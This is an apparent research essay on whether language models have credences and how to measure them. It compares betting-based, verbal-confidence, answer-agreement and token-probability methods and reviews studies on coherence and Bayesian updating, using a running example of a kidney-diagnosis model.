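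The kidney model could have state-dependent utilities too. Suppose a point has four times as much utility for it if the patient is ill, perhaps because its training penalised mistakes about sick patients especially heavily. With a credence of 0.5 that the patient is ill, it would make exactly the same choices as a model with a credence of 0.8 for which a point always has the same utility. For both, winning a point if the patient is ill counts four times as much as losing a point if he is well. Both would also respond in the same way to the opposite bet, so offering it wouldn't distinguish them.

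The natural reply is to offer a reward whose value does not depend on the patient's health. Invented points that buy nothing may be better than the husband's dollars. But the choices alone could not confirm that the points have the same value whatever the patient's health, since the choices would be the same if their value differed.

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a more general problem. Any preferences that fit one set of credences also fit others, if we change the rule for combining credences and utilities into a choice. Zynda's own example uses a scale of credence that runs from 1 to 10. One can dismiss that as a change of units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But we could instead square the doctor's credences, so that 0.7 in illness becomes 0.49 and 0.3 in health becomes 0.09, and say that she weights each utility by the square root of her credence. She would make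 the same choices as before, but her credences would no longer add up to 1.

A behaviourist can say that these are two descriptions of one set of facts. The paper that accompanies Elliott's slides, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, develops an account of when that is so and applies it to several representations that fit the same preferences, including a state-dependent one. It concludes that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. If so, two agents could differ in their credences without differing in any preference. A defender of revealed belief in the broader sense can also take into account what the agents say. If the doctor says "70 per cent" and never "49", it is simpler to describe her credence as 0.7.

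Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in a 2007 paper on what degrees of belief are, imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He gazes at the mountains, quite sure which is which. He seems to have credences, but nobody could derive them from his preferences. The behaviourist might reply that the monk's credences are those he would reveal if he came to want something. But some ways of coming to want things would also change what he believes, and we would need a reason to pick the ones that leave his credences unchanged. The monk is a useful comparison for anyone who suspects that a language model has information about the world but no desires.

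Meacham and Weisberg mainly object that a representation need not be true of the thing it represents. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. In their fullest example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would therefore continue to assign him his old credences.

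A behaviourist may answer that this Holmes is impossible, because credences and preferences cannot come apart so completely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption to the theorem, and that the assumption faces a dilemma:

- If it is an empirical claim about how people's minds work, the evidence is against it. Many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a computer that costs $2,295, and people who know that cockroaches are harmless still leave the room to avoid one.
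- If it is a definition, no evidence can refute it, but then the number it defines may have little to do with what we ordinarily call confidence, and people who break the axioms have no such number.

One could claim instead that the theorem describes people approximately, as the physics of frictionless planes describes real ones. Meacham and Weisberg think that rival theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, approximate human choices better. But this evidence is about humans, and a language model might obey the axioms more closely than we do. The empirical claim would then be more plausible for the model than for the doctor. The problem about Holmes would remain, because his preferences satisfy the axioms perfectly.

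Some philosophers still defend the behavioural reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision theory as behavioural. Someone who accepts this can still think credences are mental states, but she should not assume that the numbers she derives from choices are those states.

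### What does a language model prefer?

All of these methods need an agent with preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another, roughly, as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. If that is a mental attitude, we would have to know something about a language model's mind before we could measure its credences. Economists often avoid this difficulty by treating preference and choice as the same thing, a view described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*. On this view, the kidney model's preference for declining the bet is just its choice to decline.

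This makes preferences easy to attribute, but not every pattern of choice meets the theorems' conditions. If a model always picks the first option listed, its apparent preference between taking a bet and declining it reverses when the options are reordered, and no set of credences explains both choices. Random sampling also means that the same model may accept a bet in one conversation and refuse it in the next. A tester could treat the odds at which the model accepts half the time as its point of indifference. That works if the model accepts more often as the odds improve, but a model that accepts six times in ten at any odds has no such point.

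Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that standard betting methods can measure a language model's beliefs. They say it is unclear whether models have preferences. They add that a model cannot receive the money we promise it, and might not care about money if it could. They also say that models do no long-term planning and have few ways to affect the world. They conclude that researchers should look for beliefs inside the model, where they can inspect and alter everything.

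The point about payment seems to me weaker than the others.

People try hard to win points at cards even though they can't spend them, so what matters is whether the points guide their play. The description of models' limited behaviour also fits the chatbots of 2024 better than agents that can book tests and cancel appointments, but the doubt about models' preferences remains.

A tester might try to settle what the model values by telling it that its only aim is to earn as many points as possible. A model that follows this instruction will act, at least in that conversation, as though it valued only points. The tester can check whether it does so by telling it that a coin is fair and offering it bets on heads. With one point at stake, it should accept any bet that wins more than one point and refuse any that wins less. If it refuses to risk one point to win two on the coin, its refusal in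 the kidney case is little evidence of its credence about kidneys.

A model might pass this test and still be more cautious about patients than about coins. The tester could check for this by telling the model that 40 patients in a group of 100 are ill, then offering a bet that one drawn at random is ill. A model that maximises expected points should accept at two points to one, since 40 per cent is above the threshold of one third. If the model accepts this bet but then refuses the same bet on the doctor's patient, a low credence becomes the better explanation of the refusal.

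So an instruction can give a model enough of a preference for us to work out a credence from its choices, whether or not it wants things as people do. That credence depends on the hypothesis that the model is following the instruction, just as the husband's depends on a hypothesis about what money means to him. The model may also calculate its choice from its stated credence. For example, it might write that the chance of illness is 70 per cent, work out that the bet is worth 1.1 points and accept. The bet is then hardly an independent check on the report, which matters for experiments that compare the two.

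### Keeling and Street's mentalist reading

Keeling and Street read scientists as mentalists partly because the scientists cite models' reports and repeated answers rather than the models' choices. This argument is weak because, as Dietrich and List's example of an archaeologist shows, the evidence someone uses does not settle what her claim is about. An economist who thinks credences are only patterns of choice might still send out a questionnaire, because it is a cheap way to predict what people will choose. Some researchers, such as Smolin and Wilder, now cite models' choices, but that does not make them behaviourists.

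Keeling and Street also quote researchers who compare models to students in an exam. Two students may give the same answer although one is sure of it and the other is guessing, and two models may differ in the same way. Keeling and Street take the comparison to show that the researchers mean the same kind of state that people have, with the same role in causing behaviour. But a behaviourist can also describe the difference, because a confident student or model would stake more marks on the answer than one that was guessing.

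Their better argument is that a mere summary of choices could give no insight into how a model processes a question. This claims slightly too much. A car's fuel consumption summarises how far it goes on a litre and doesn't cause the car to do anything, but a mechanic can learn from it that something is wrong with the engine. Researchers could similarly learn from a choice-revealed credence what a model's inner workings have to account for. The credence could not itself be one of those workings, so a researcher who says that the model refused a bet because its credence was low, and means that the credence helped to cause the refusal, needs the mentalist reading.

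## Reports, repeated answers and token probabilities as measures of credence

Researchers usually measure a language model's credence by asking it how sure it is, by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, or by looking up the probability it assigns to a word such as "True". None of these methods involves bets. Keeling and Street argue that none of them is clearly reliable. They think it quite possible that models have credences but that scientists generally get them wrong.

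The methods can give different numbers. Suppose the kidney model outputs "70 per cent" when the doctor asks how likely her patient is to be ill. When she asks for a diagnosis in 100 separate conversations, it outputs "ill" every time. After the prompt "This patient has chronic kidney disease. True or false?", it assigns a probability of 0.88 to "True". It isn't obvious that all three methods measure credence, so these may not be three conflicting credences.

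### Asking for a number

In Keeling and Street's example, a researcher asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model replies "75%", and the researcher records a credence of 0.75. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a common variant, in which the researcher shows the model an answer it has already given and asks for the probability that the answer is correct.

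Both versions assume that the model has some degree of confidence and that this confidence influences the number it prints. Keeling and Street object that, because of random sampling, the printed number is only one of several the model could have printed, so a single report cannot directly indicate a credence.

A model's reported confidence may indicate its credence even if it varies between trials. If the model's most frequent report over 100 trials is 95 per cent, and nearly all the others lie between 93 and 97, the model is plausibly about 95 per cent sure. A person who is fairly confident may similarly say 90 per cent today and 95 tomorrow.

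A researcher can even avoid the random draw. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the model the start of a decimal, reads the probability of each possible next digit, and averages the digits' values, weighted by probability. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so a 7 counts as 0.75. Suppose that after "0." the kidney model assigns 0.3 to the digit 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.1 to 8. The average is then 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.73.

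So the randomness of sampling is a fairly minor problem. It is worse that a model may have learned to give certain numbers whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chatbots of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when asked simply for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. The doctor could collect a hundred reports from such a model and find that they agreed almost perfectly, but she would learn nothing about her patient from them.

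It also matters how a model produces its stated credence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In the first, the model's report is just a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. In the second, the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. If the first account were right, agreement between a stated credence and the token probabilities would confirm nothing, because both would measure the same thing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* supports the second account by citing evidence that the internal states from which a model retrieves its stated confidence explain some variation in that confidence that the token probabilities do not.

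### Counting the answers

In the second method, the researcher infers the credence from how much the model's answers vary. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, she infers a credence in Fincher of about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, she infers a credence in Fincher of about 0.4.

This assumes that a model spreads its answers in proportion to its credences, which people generally don't do. A doctor who is 70 per cent sure that her patient is ill, and must give a diagnosis, will say "ill" every time anyone asks, because that is her best answer. The kidney model's 100 identical diagnoses are therefore compatible with its stated credence of 70 per cent.

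Keeling and Street's own objection is that the share of agreeing answers depends on settings the user controls. One of these is the temperature. A model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities, where *x*ₖ is the logit of token *k* and *T* is the temperature:

*p*ₖ = e^(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ e^(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

If there are only two possible tokens, their probabilities at a given temperature *T* depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "ill" is 1 higher than the logit of "healthy", the probability of "ill" is 1/(1 + e^(−1/*T*)).

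| Temperature | Probability of "ill" | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

Over many conversations, the share of "ill" answers would approach the figure in the table. By changing the temperature, the doctor could make the model look fairly sure or rather doubtful without changing the patient's record or anything the model has learned. A credence presumably belongs to the model and not to the user's settings, so Keeling and Street conclude that the share of agreeing answers cannot be a reliable sign of it at every temperature.

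The best reply, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that a temperature of 1 is not arbitrary. Developers typically train a model at that temperature, adjusting its parameters until its probabilities predict text well. So 73 per cent is a better candidate for the model's credence than the other two figures.

The 73 per cent figure is still a weak candidate for the model's credence. In a model that has only learned to predict text, it is an estimate of how often "ill" comes next after a passage like this one. In a chatbot, post-training has changed the logits to favour answers that score well. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores nothing, the best policy is always to give the more likely answer, even if it is only slightly more likely. So none of the three figures is the model's credence. But if the model has a credence, it may well have affected the difference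 between the logits, which is the same in all three rows.

It seems better to treat the extra variation in a model's answers at a high temperature as noise, like a tremor in someone's handwriting, than as a sign of doubt. Someone who thinks of belief as a pattern of behaviour might say that the model is less sure at a temperature of 2, since it behaves less consistently, but a high temperature makes a model erratic about everything. For example, it becomes more likely to continue "The cat sat on the" with "train", which doesn't reflect doubts about cats.

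The sampling method has a similar effect. In top-*p* sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold *p*. If "ill" has a probability of 0.73 and the threshold is 0.7, "ill" is the only token left, and the model gives that answer in every conversation. Keeling and Street suggest setting the threshold to 1, so that the program draws each token with the probability the model gave it.

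These settings matter when comparing experiments. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. The chance of getting that answer 30 times in a row is about 4 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, which some researchers use, the chance rises to about 28 per cent.

### Why repeated answers might track anything

Keeling and Street see no positive reason to think that the share of agreeing answers reflects a credence, even with the right settings, because nobody has described a mechanism that connects the two. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes part of one. It studies base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training, and finds that their repeated answers are well calibrated when answers with the same meaning count as the same. Roughly, if 70 per cent of a model's answers to each of many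 questions agree, the model gets about 70 per cent of those questions right.

Nobody trained the models to be calibrated in this way. The proposed explanation is that calibration comes from predicting tokens well. If a model can easily predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, it could also easily correct a mismatch between that distribution and the truth. The correction would improve its token predictions, so training should already have made it. The theory implies that a model loses this calibration when it cannot predict its answers in advance, for instance because it reasons at length first, and the experiments support this. They also show that post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, systematically breaks the calibration.

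This is a good explanation of why a base model's answers match the truth as often as they do. Keeling and Street asked for something slightly different, a mechanism leading from a credence to the answers, and this explanation doesn't mention credences. It also doesn't cover the doctor's chatbot, which has had post-training and may reason before it replies.

### Do confident answers survive related questions?

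Giving the same answer to a question 30 times shows only one of the many dispositions that Ryle would count as part of a belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all of 30 trials and added misleading material to the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when told that other agents agreed on Palis.

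Xu and colleagues conclude from the drop that repeated agreement is a superficial measure of belief, but this doesn't follow in cases like Viana's. A person can be very sure of something and still change her mind when several colleagues contradict her, since what they say is evidence. Her lower credence afterwards doesn't show that she was unsure before.

Some of their tests avoid this problem by using true statements about somebody else as the misleading material, such as facts about Leibniz when the question is about Newton. These statements give the model no reason to change its answer. If it does so anyway, its original opinion was less settled than 30 identical answers suggested.

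To predict which answers will hold, Xu and colleagues ask the model about related facts, about eight per original question on average. They multiply the share of correct answers to the original question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones. Suppose the model always gets the original question and two related ones right, but gets two others right only half the time. Its score is 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71.

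They then compared the 35 per cent of questions with the highest scores and the 35 per cent with the lowest, using only questions that the models had initially answered correctly every time. The table shows how far accuracy fell when other agents applied pressure.

| Model | Fall for high-scoring questions | Fall for low-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
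| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2 | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Related questions thus pick up a difference that repeating the original question misses. Ryle would have expected this, and it favours treating belief as a cluster of dispositions over treating it as one much-repeated answer. But the score counts only correct answers, so it measures knowledge better than belief. A model that firmly thought Palis had held the post, and answered every related question accordingly, would score zero. A measure of belief would have to compare the model's answers with one another, whether or not they were true. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) moves in that direction by proposing to judge an answer's credibility by its consistency across contexts.

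### From tokens to propositions

The third method uses the model's output probabilities instead of sampling answers. After the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", a probability of 0.75 for "True" supposedly shows a credence of 0.75. Researchers can also use the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This penalises long answers, since ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Some researchers therefore take the geometric mean, which here is 0.9.

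Keeling and Street object that these probabilities belong to tokens, whereas credences concern propositions. A researcher needs a bridge principle, a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities, and Keeling and Street consider three. Suppose the doctor asks "Is this patient ill?" and the model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.15 to words with the same meaning, such as "yes" and "sure", 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words.

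- The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes" alone, which is 0.50. This ignores the other ways of saying yes.
- The additive principle adds them in and gets 0.65. But the figures for yes and no then add up to only 0.85, because some probability goes to other words.
- The normalised principle divides by that total, and 0.65/0.85 is about 0.76. This leaves out "Probably", which does express an attitude to the question.

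There is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent probability of "Probably" with a 65 per cent probability of an outright yes. Rewording the question as "Is it true that this patient is ill?" can also change all the probabilities, and Keeling and Street see no reason to prefer one wording to the other.

These objections depend partly on each principle's claim that the credence *equals* some figure. A researcher could claim only that the figure tends to rise and fall with the credence, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high is still useful for tracking changes in temperature. She could also tell the model to answer only "True" or "False", which leaves little probability for "Probably", and average over several wordings. Keeling and Street mention something like this averaging in a footnote, and reply that it would need a separate argument that the result reliably reflects credences.

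They have reason to want that argument, because a problem would remain even with a perfect rule for sorting words into yes and no. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that different stages of training and different uses of a model require different output probabilities. A model that estimates how often each word occurs in a body of text should give each word a probability that matches its frequency, while a model meant to give the best response should concentrate its probability on that response. An ideal assistant that was 70 per cent sure the patient was ill might therefore assign nearly 1 to "True". Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its output.

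*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues instead that output probabilities have a theoretical advantage, because they give direct access to the distribution the model has learned and do not depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. This is true, but the distribution is over words. Direct access to it is useful to a linguist who wants to know which sentence the model treats as more natural, but much less useful to the doctor.

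The difference is easiest to see when the answer is itself a probability. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) uses entropy to measure how certain a model is of its next token. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. A model asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads may put all its probability on "50". Its entropy is then 0, so it is completely certain of its next token, even though its answer is that heads and tails are equally likely.

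Token probabilities can also be hard to obtain. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) added up the probabilities of all the tokens that meant "yes" or "no". OpenAI disclosed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the companies behind Claude 3 and Mistral Large disclosed none, so the researchers asked those two models each question 23 times and counted the answers. Most models had values close to 0 or 1. They may have been nearly certain of everything, but one would also expect such values from models that simply give their best answer.

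### Mondal's "revealed belief"

The term "revealed belief" has three rival uses. The broad sense includes a system's reports, while a narrower one, modelled on the economists' revealed preference, covers only its choices. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal and colleagues (2024) use the term in a third sense, for the probability distribution a model computes over possible outcomes when it simply continues a text. They contrast this with its stated answer to a multiple-choice question about the same outcomes.

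For instance, one can ask a model how likely a fair die is to land on three, or give it a story in which somebody rolls the die, stop just before the result, and look at the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The latest version of the study tests open models from 2024 and 2025 on about 1,300 such cases, involving one to three dice with 4 to 12 faces, coins, medical diagnoses and choices between labelled options.

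Mondal and colleagues found that the models could often state the right probabilities but did not follow them when continuing the text. In one test, the researchers told the models in the prompt that all the options were equally likely. The table shows how much probability three of the ten models assigned to option "A".

| Model | Two options | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
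| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Correct probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Models generally preferred whichever outcome came first in the prompt. One Mistral model preferred the word "Left" more than the order of the options could explain. An earlier roll of the die also shifted the models' probabilities for the next roll, even when they were told that the two were independent. In the medical cases, some models strongly favoured a less likely diagnosis over a more likely one.

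When the options are equally likely, these models do not seem to have two beliefs about the die, one for answering questions and one for telling stories. A novelist who knows that a coin is fair may have it land heads in every book she writes, because the story needs some result and either will do. Likewise, a model that almost always continues with "A" may have a habit of choosing that letter without believing that A is the more likely outcome. So these cases show at most one belief, which the stated answer expresses and the completion does not measure. The latest version of the study may reflect this, since it uses the term "implicit probabilistic reasoning" instead of "revealed belief".

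In the diagnosis cases, unlike the others, the more likely outcome is the better one to write. If a junior doctor could recite the odds correctly but kept putting the less likely disease in her notes, her colleagues would doubt that she had absorbed the odds. A model that does this has an in-between belief, in Schwitzgebel's sense. This result also matters most in practice, because a hospital might well use a model to draft notes and never ask it for a probability.

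Completions are also sometimes better informed than stated answers. In the 2024 version of the study, some prompts gave partial information about a roll, such as that the result was even. The completions then gave odd numbers a probability close to zero, while the stated answers were generally much worse. One might doubt that a model that fails in this way has any definite credence about the roll. However, the two scores are not directly comparable, because Mondal and colleagues scored stated answers by how often the model chose the wrong option, and completions by the largest gap between the model's probability and the correct one for any outcome.

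### Comparing the measures

Researchers have compared these measures since 2023, with conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews three of the older comparisons. In one, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of sampled answers. In another, token probabilities did better on less common questions, and in a third, agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence. The models in those studies are now mainly of historical interest, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* finds a reason for the conflict that does not depend on the models. Which measure looks better can change with how the measures are compared, even when the answers are identical.

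*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested all three methods with GPT-4.1 mini on the same 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. The share of agreeing answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True". But stated confidence was the best guide to which questions the model should decline to answer. With only 50 questions, none of these differences means much. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.31 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.54. On 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model stated its confidence in a usable form only three times.

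A more basic difficulty with using such comparisons to find a model's credence is that they all test which measure best predicts whether the model is *right*. Suppose a doctor is 95 per cent sure of every diagnosis she makes but is right 60 per cent of the time. An accurate measure of her credences would give 95 per cent and would therefore be badly calibrated. A measure that gave 60 per cent would do much better in the comparison but would be wrong about how sure she is.

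Asking which measure best fits the rest of what a model says and does makes more sense as a way to find out what it thinks. Smolin and Wilder do this by treating every response as a noisy measurement of one underlying degree of belief. They find that stated probabilities measure it relatively well, especially in the most capable models. On that approach, the doctor should give the kidney model's "70 per cent" more weight than its 100 identical diagnoses, and treat all of them as evidence about a degree of belief that may differ from any single response.

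## Do a model's reports and decisions fit a single credence?

If the kidney model's answers are all noisy measurements of one degree of belief, they should fit together in ways that researchers can check. Its credence that the patient is ill and its credence that he isn't should add up to 1. A bad blood test should raise its credence that he is ill by the amount the rules of probability require. The model should also bet and order tests as someone with that credence would.

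### Do the reports agree with one another?

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Researchers often test three consequences of those rules:

- The credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1.
- If one proposition implies another, it cannot be the more likely of the two. The patient can't be more likely to have both kidney disease and diabetes than to have kidney disease.
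- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same credence.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths combined such judgements into sums that always equal zero for a coherent judge. One sum adds the credences in A and in B, then subtracts the credences in "A and B" and in "A or B". They tested models that are now outdated, and found that the models' judgements often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

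Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested later models on questions about future events, such as whether a film will score at least 95 per cent on a review site. They wrote ten scenarios for each of the three rules and counted how often a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the answers. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, a Dutch book was possible in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

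The difference probably arises because a model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation. Once "60 per cent ill" is in the context window, the model can get "40 per cent not ill" by subtraction alone, as anyone could with a stranger's credences. So coherence within a conversation shows that a model can apply the rules to figures in front of it, but is much weaker evidence that it had coherent credences before the doctor asked.

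Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models are incoherent across conversations because they have no persistent representation that all their answers draw on. That may be right, but random sampling could also explain some of the conflict. Suppose the kidney model has a stable credence of 0.6 in "ill", and its reports vary by a few points. It might report 0.62 for "ill" in one conversation and 0.41 for "not ill" in another. These add up to 1.03, so a bookmaker could make three cents. Counting Dutch books gives this the same weight as a loss of thirty cents. A better test would average many reports on each question and check whether the averages are coherent.

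### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem specifies how a credence should change with new evidence. Suppose the model gives the patient a 20 per cent chance of being ill, and estimates that 60 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones have swollen ankles. If his ankles are swollen, its credence that he is ill should rise to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.43. If it reports 0.8 instead, the report is inconsistent with its earlier figures, whatever the true frequencies are.

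Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test with four fixed hypotheses in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They asked models for their initial credences and for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, multiplied the two, and measured how far the models' updated credences were from the result. The models did not consistently update as Bayes' theorem requires.

An earlier study used token probabilities instead of reports. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models of up to about 15 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the text "My favourite author is" can continue with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers." The test has four steps:

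1. Without the evidence, divide the probability of "Jane Austen" by that of "William Shakespeare". This gives the prior odds, say 1 to 2.
2. Put each author's name in the text first, and compare how probable the sentence about social observers is afterwards. If it is six times as probable after "Jane Austen", the likelihood ratio is 6.
3. Put the evidence first and work out the odds of the two authors again. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds should be 6 × 1/2, or 3 to 1.
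4. Take logarithms, so that the change in the log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio. Repeat this for 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and preceding text.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes that Bayes' theorem requires and those that occur. The table shows it for the smaller and larger models that Imran and colleagues compared in three families. The gradient is the average actual change per unit of required change, so it should be 1.

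| Model | Parameters | Coefficient | Gradient | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient rose steadily with size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure how much the odds changed. At a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about three. Every model changed its odds too little. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect the cause is that the evidence sentences were so much less probable than the authors'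 names.

It is also unclear whether these are credences, since, like other token probabilities, they concern how a text will continue. Even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test. Steps 2 and 3 put the same sentences in opposite orders, and people may have different reasons for writing each version, so the frequencies of the two kinds of text need not fit together as the theorem requires. Imran and colleagues doubt that token probabilities are a good stand-in for the beliefs that guide action. Their result supports the modest claim that larger base models respond to evidence in a more orderly way.

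Reasoning before answering makes a bigger difference than model size. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an animal from yes-or-no answers. For each animal it was considering, each model estimated how likely each answer would be. The researchers then compared the model's overall credences with those that followed from its estimates. Without reasoning, the two diverged widely after a few questions, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten.

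In another test, models received invented families of proteins and all the probabilities needed to classify a specimen. Recent models that reasoned before answering gave almost exactly the right credences, and their errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version that required a simulation, models that couldn't run one sometimes made up its output. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct answers once it could write and run code.

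Recent models seem to reach coherent credences by working them out when they need them. Someone who works out that 17 × 24 is 408 did not necessarily believe it beforehand, and a model that calculates a coherent figure may likewise be forming a new opinion rather than reporting one it already had. The behaviourist can reasonably say that the model has the credence once the calculation is in its context window, but it is less clear that the model had it before then.

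Sometimes a model's credences change without any new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and its probabilities for the answers drift in the early rounds. A coherent agent could not predict the direction of such a change, because if it expected to become surer of an answer merely by repeating it, it would already be surer.

### Reports against bets and searches

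Even perfectly coherent reports would not help the doctor much if the model acted as though they were false. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and measured each model's confidence from its reports and its token probabilities. Then they told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

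Suppose the market gives an event a 25 per cent chance and the model's credence is 50 per cent. If the model maximises its expected money, it should stake all $100 on the event. If its utility is the logarithm of its money, which makes it more cautious, it should stake (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or a third of the money. In a warm-up with a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed these bets, and most of the others at least chose the right side.

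The models did much worse on the real questions. No model chose the side that fitted its measured confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and many, including the GPT models, chose the opposite side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been.

Seeing the market's probability could explain why a model bets less on an event than its stated confidence would suggest, but not why it bets against the event. The models gave their confidence before they saw the market's probability, which is itself evidence. A model that thought an event 80 per cent likely might reasonably become less sure on learning that the market's probability is 30 per cent. But to bet against the event, it would have to end up below 30 per cent, and the market's figure is no reason to go that far.

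A better defence is that the models may have misunderstood what makes a bet good. If a model's credence is 0.6 and the market's probability is 0.8, the event is overpriced and the model should bet against it. A model that backs whichever outcome it thinks more likely would bet on it. The coin test would not reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. Pal and colleagues found that each model's choices of side under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets were not random. A decision theorist could take them to reveal stable credences that differ from the reported ones, but they might equally come from a consistent mistake about betting.

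The other two experiments did not require models to understand odds. In one, Pal and colleagues asked trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592, and offered a reliable search tool for use only when the model was unsure. There is no single level of confidence at which a model ought to search, so they checked only whether it searched more often when it was less confident. Most models did, but only slightly. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no relationship to how often those models searched.

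In the final experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. GPT-4o and its smaller version were best at defending the answers they were confident of and giving up the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than much smaller models. Across all the experiments, well-calibrated models were only slightly more likely to act consistently with their confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17. This is a rough figure from seven models, but it suggests that improving a model's calibration may not make its actions more consistent with its confidence.

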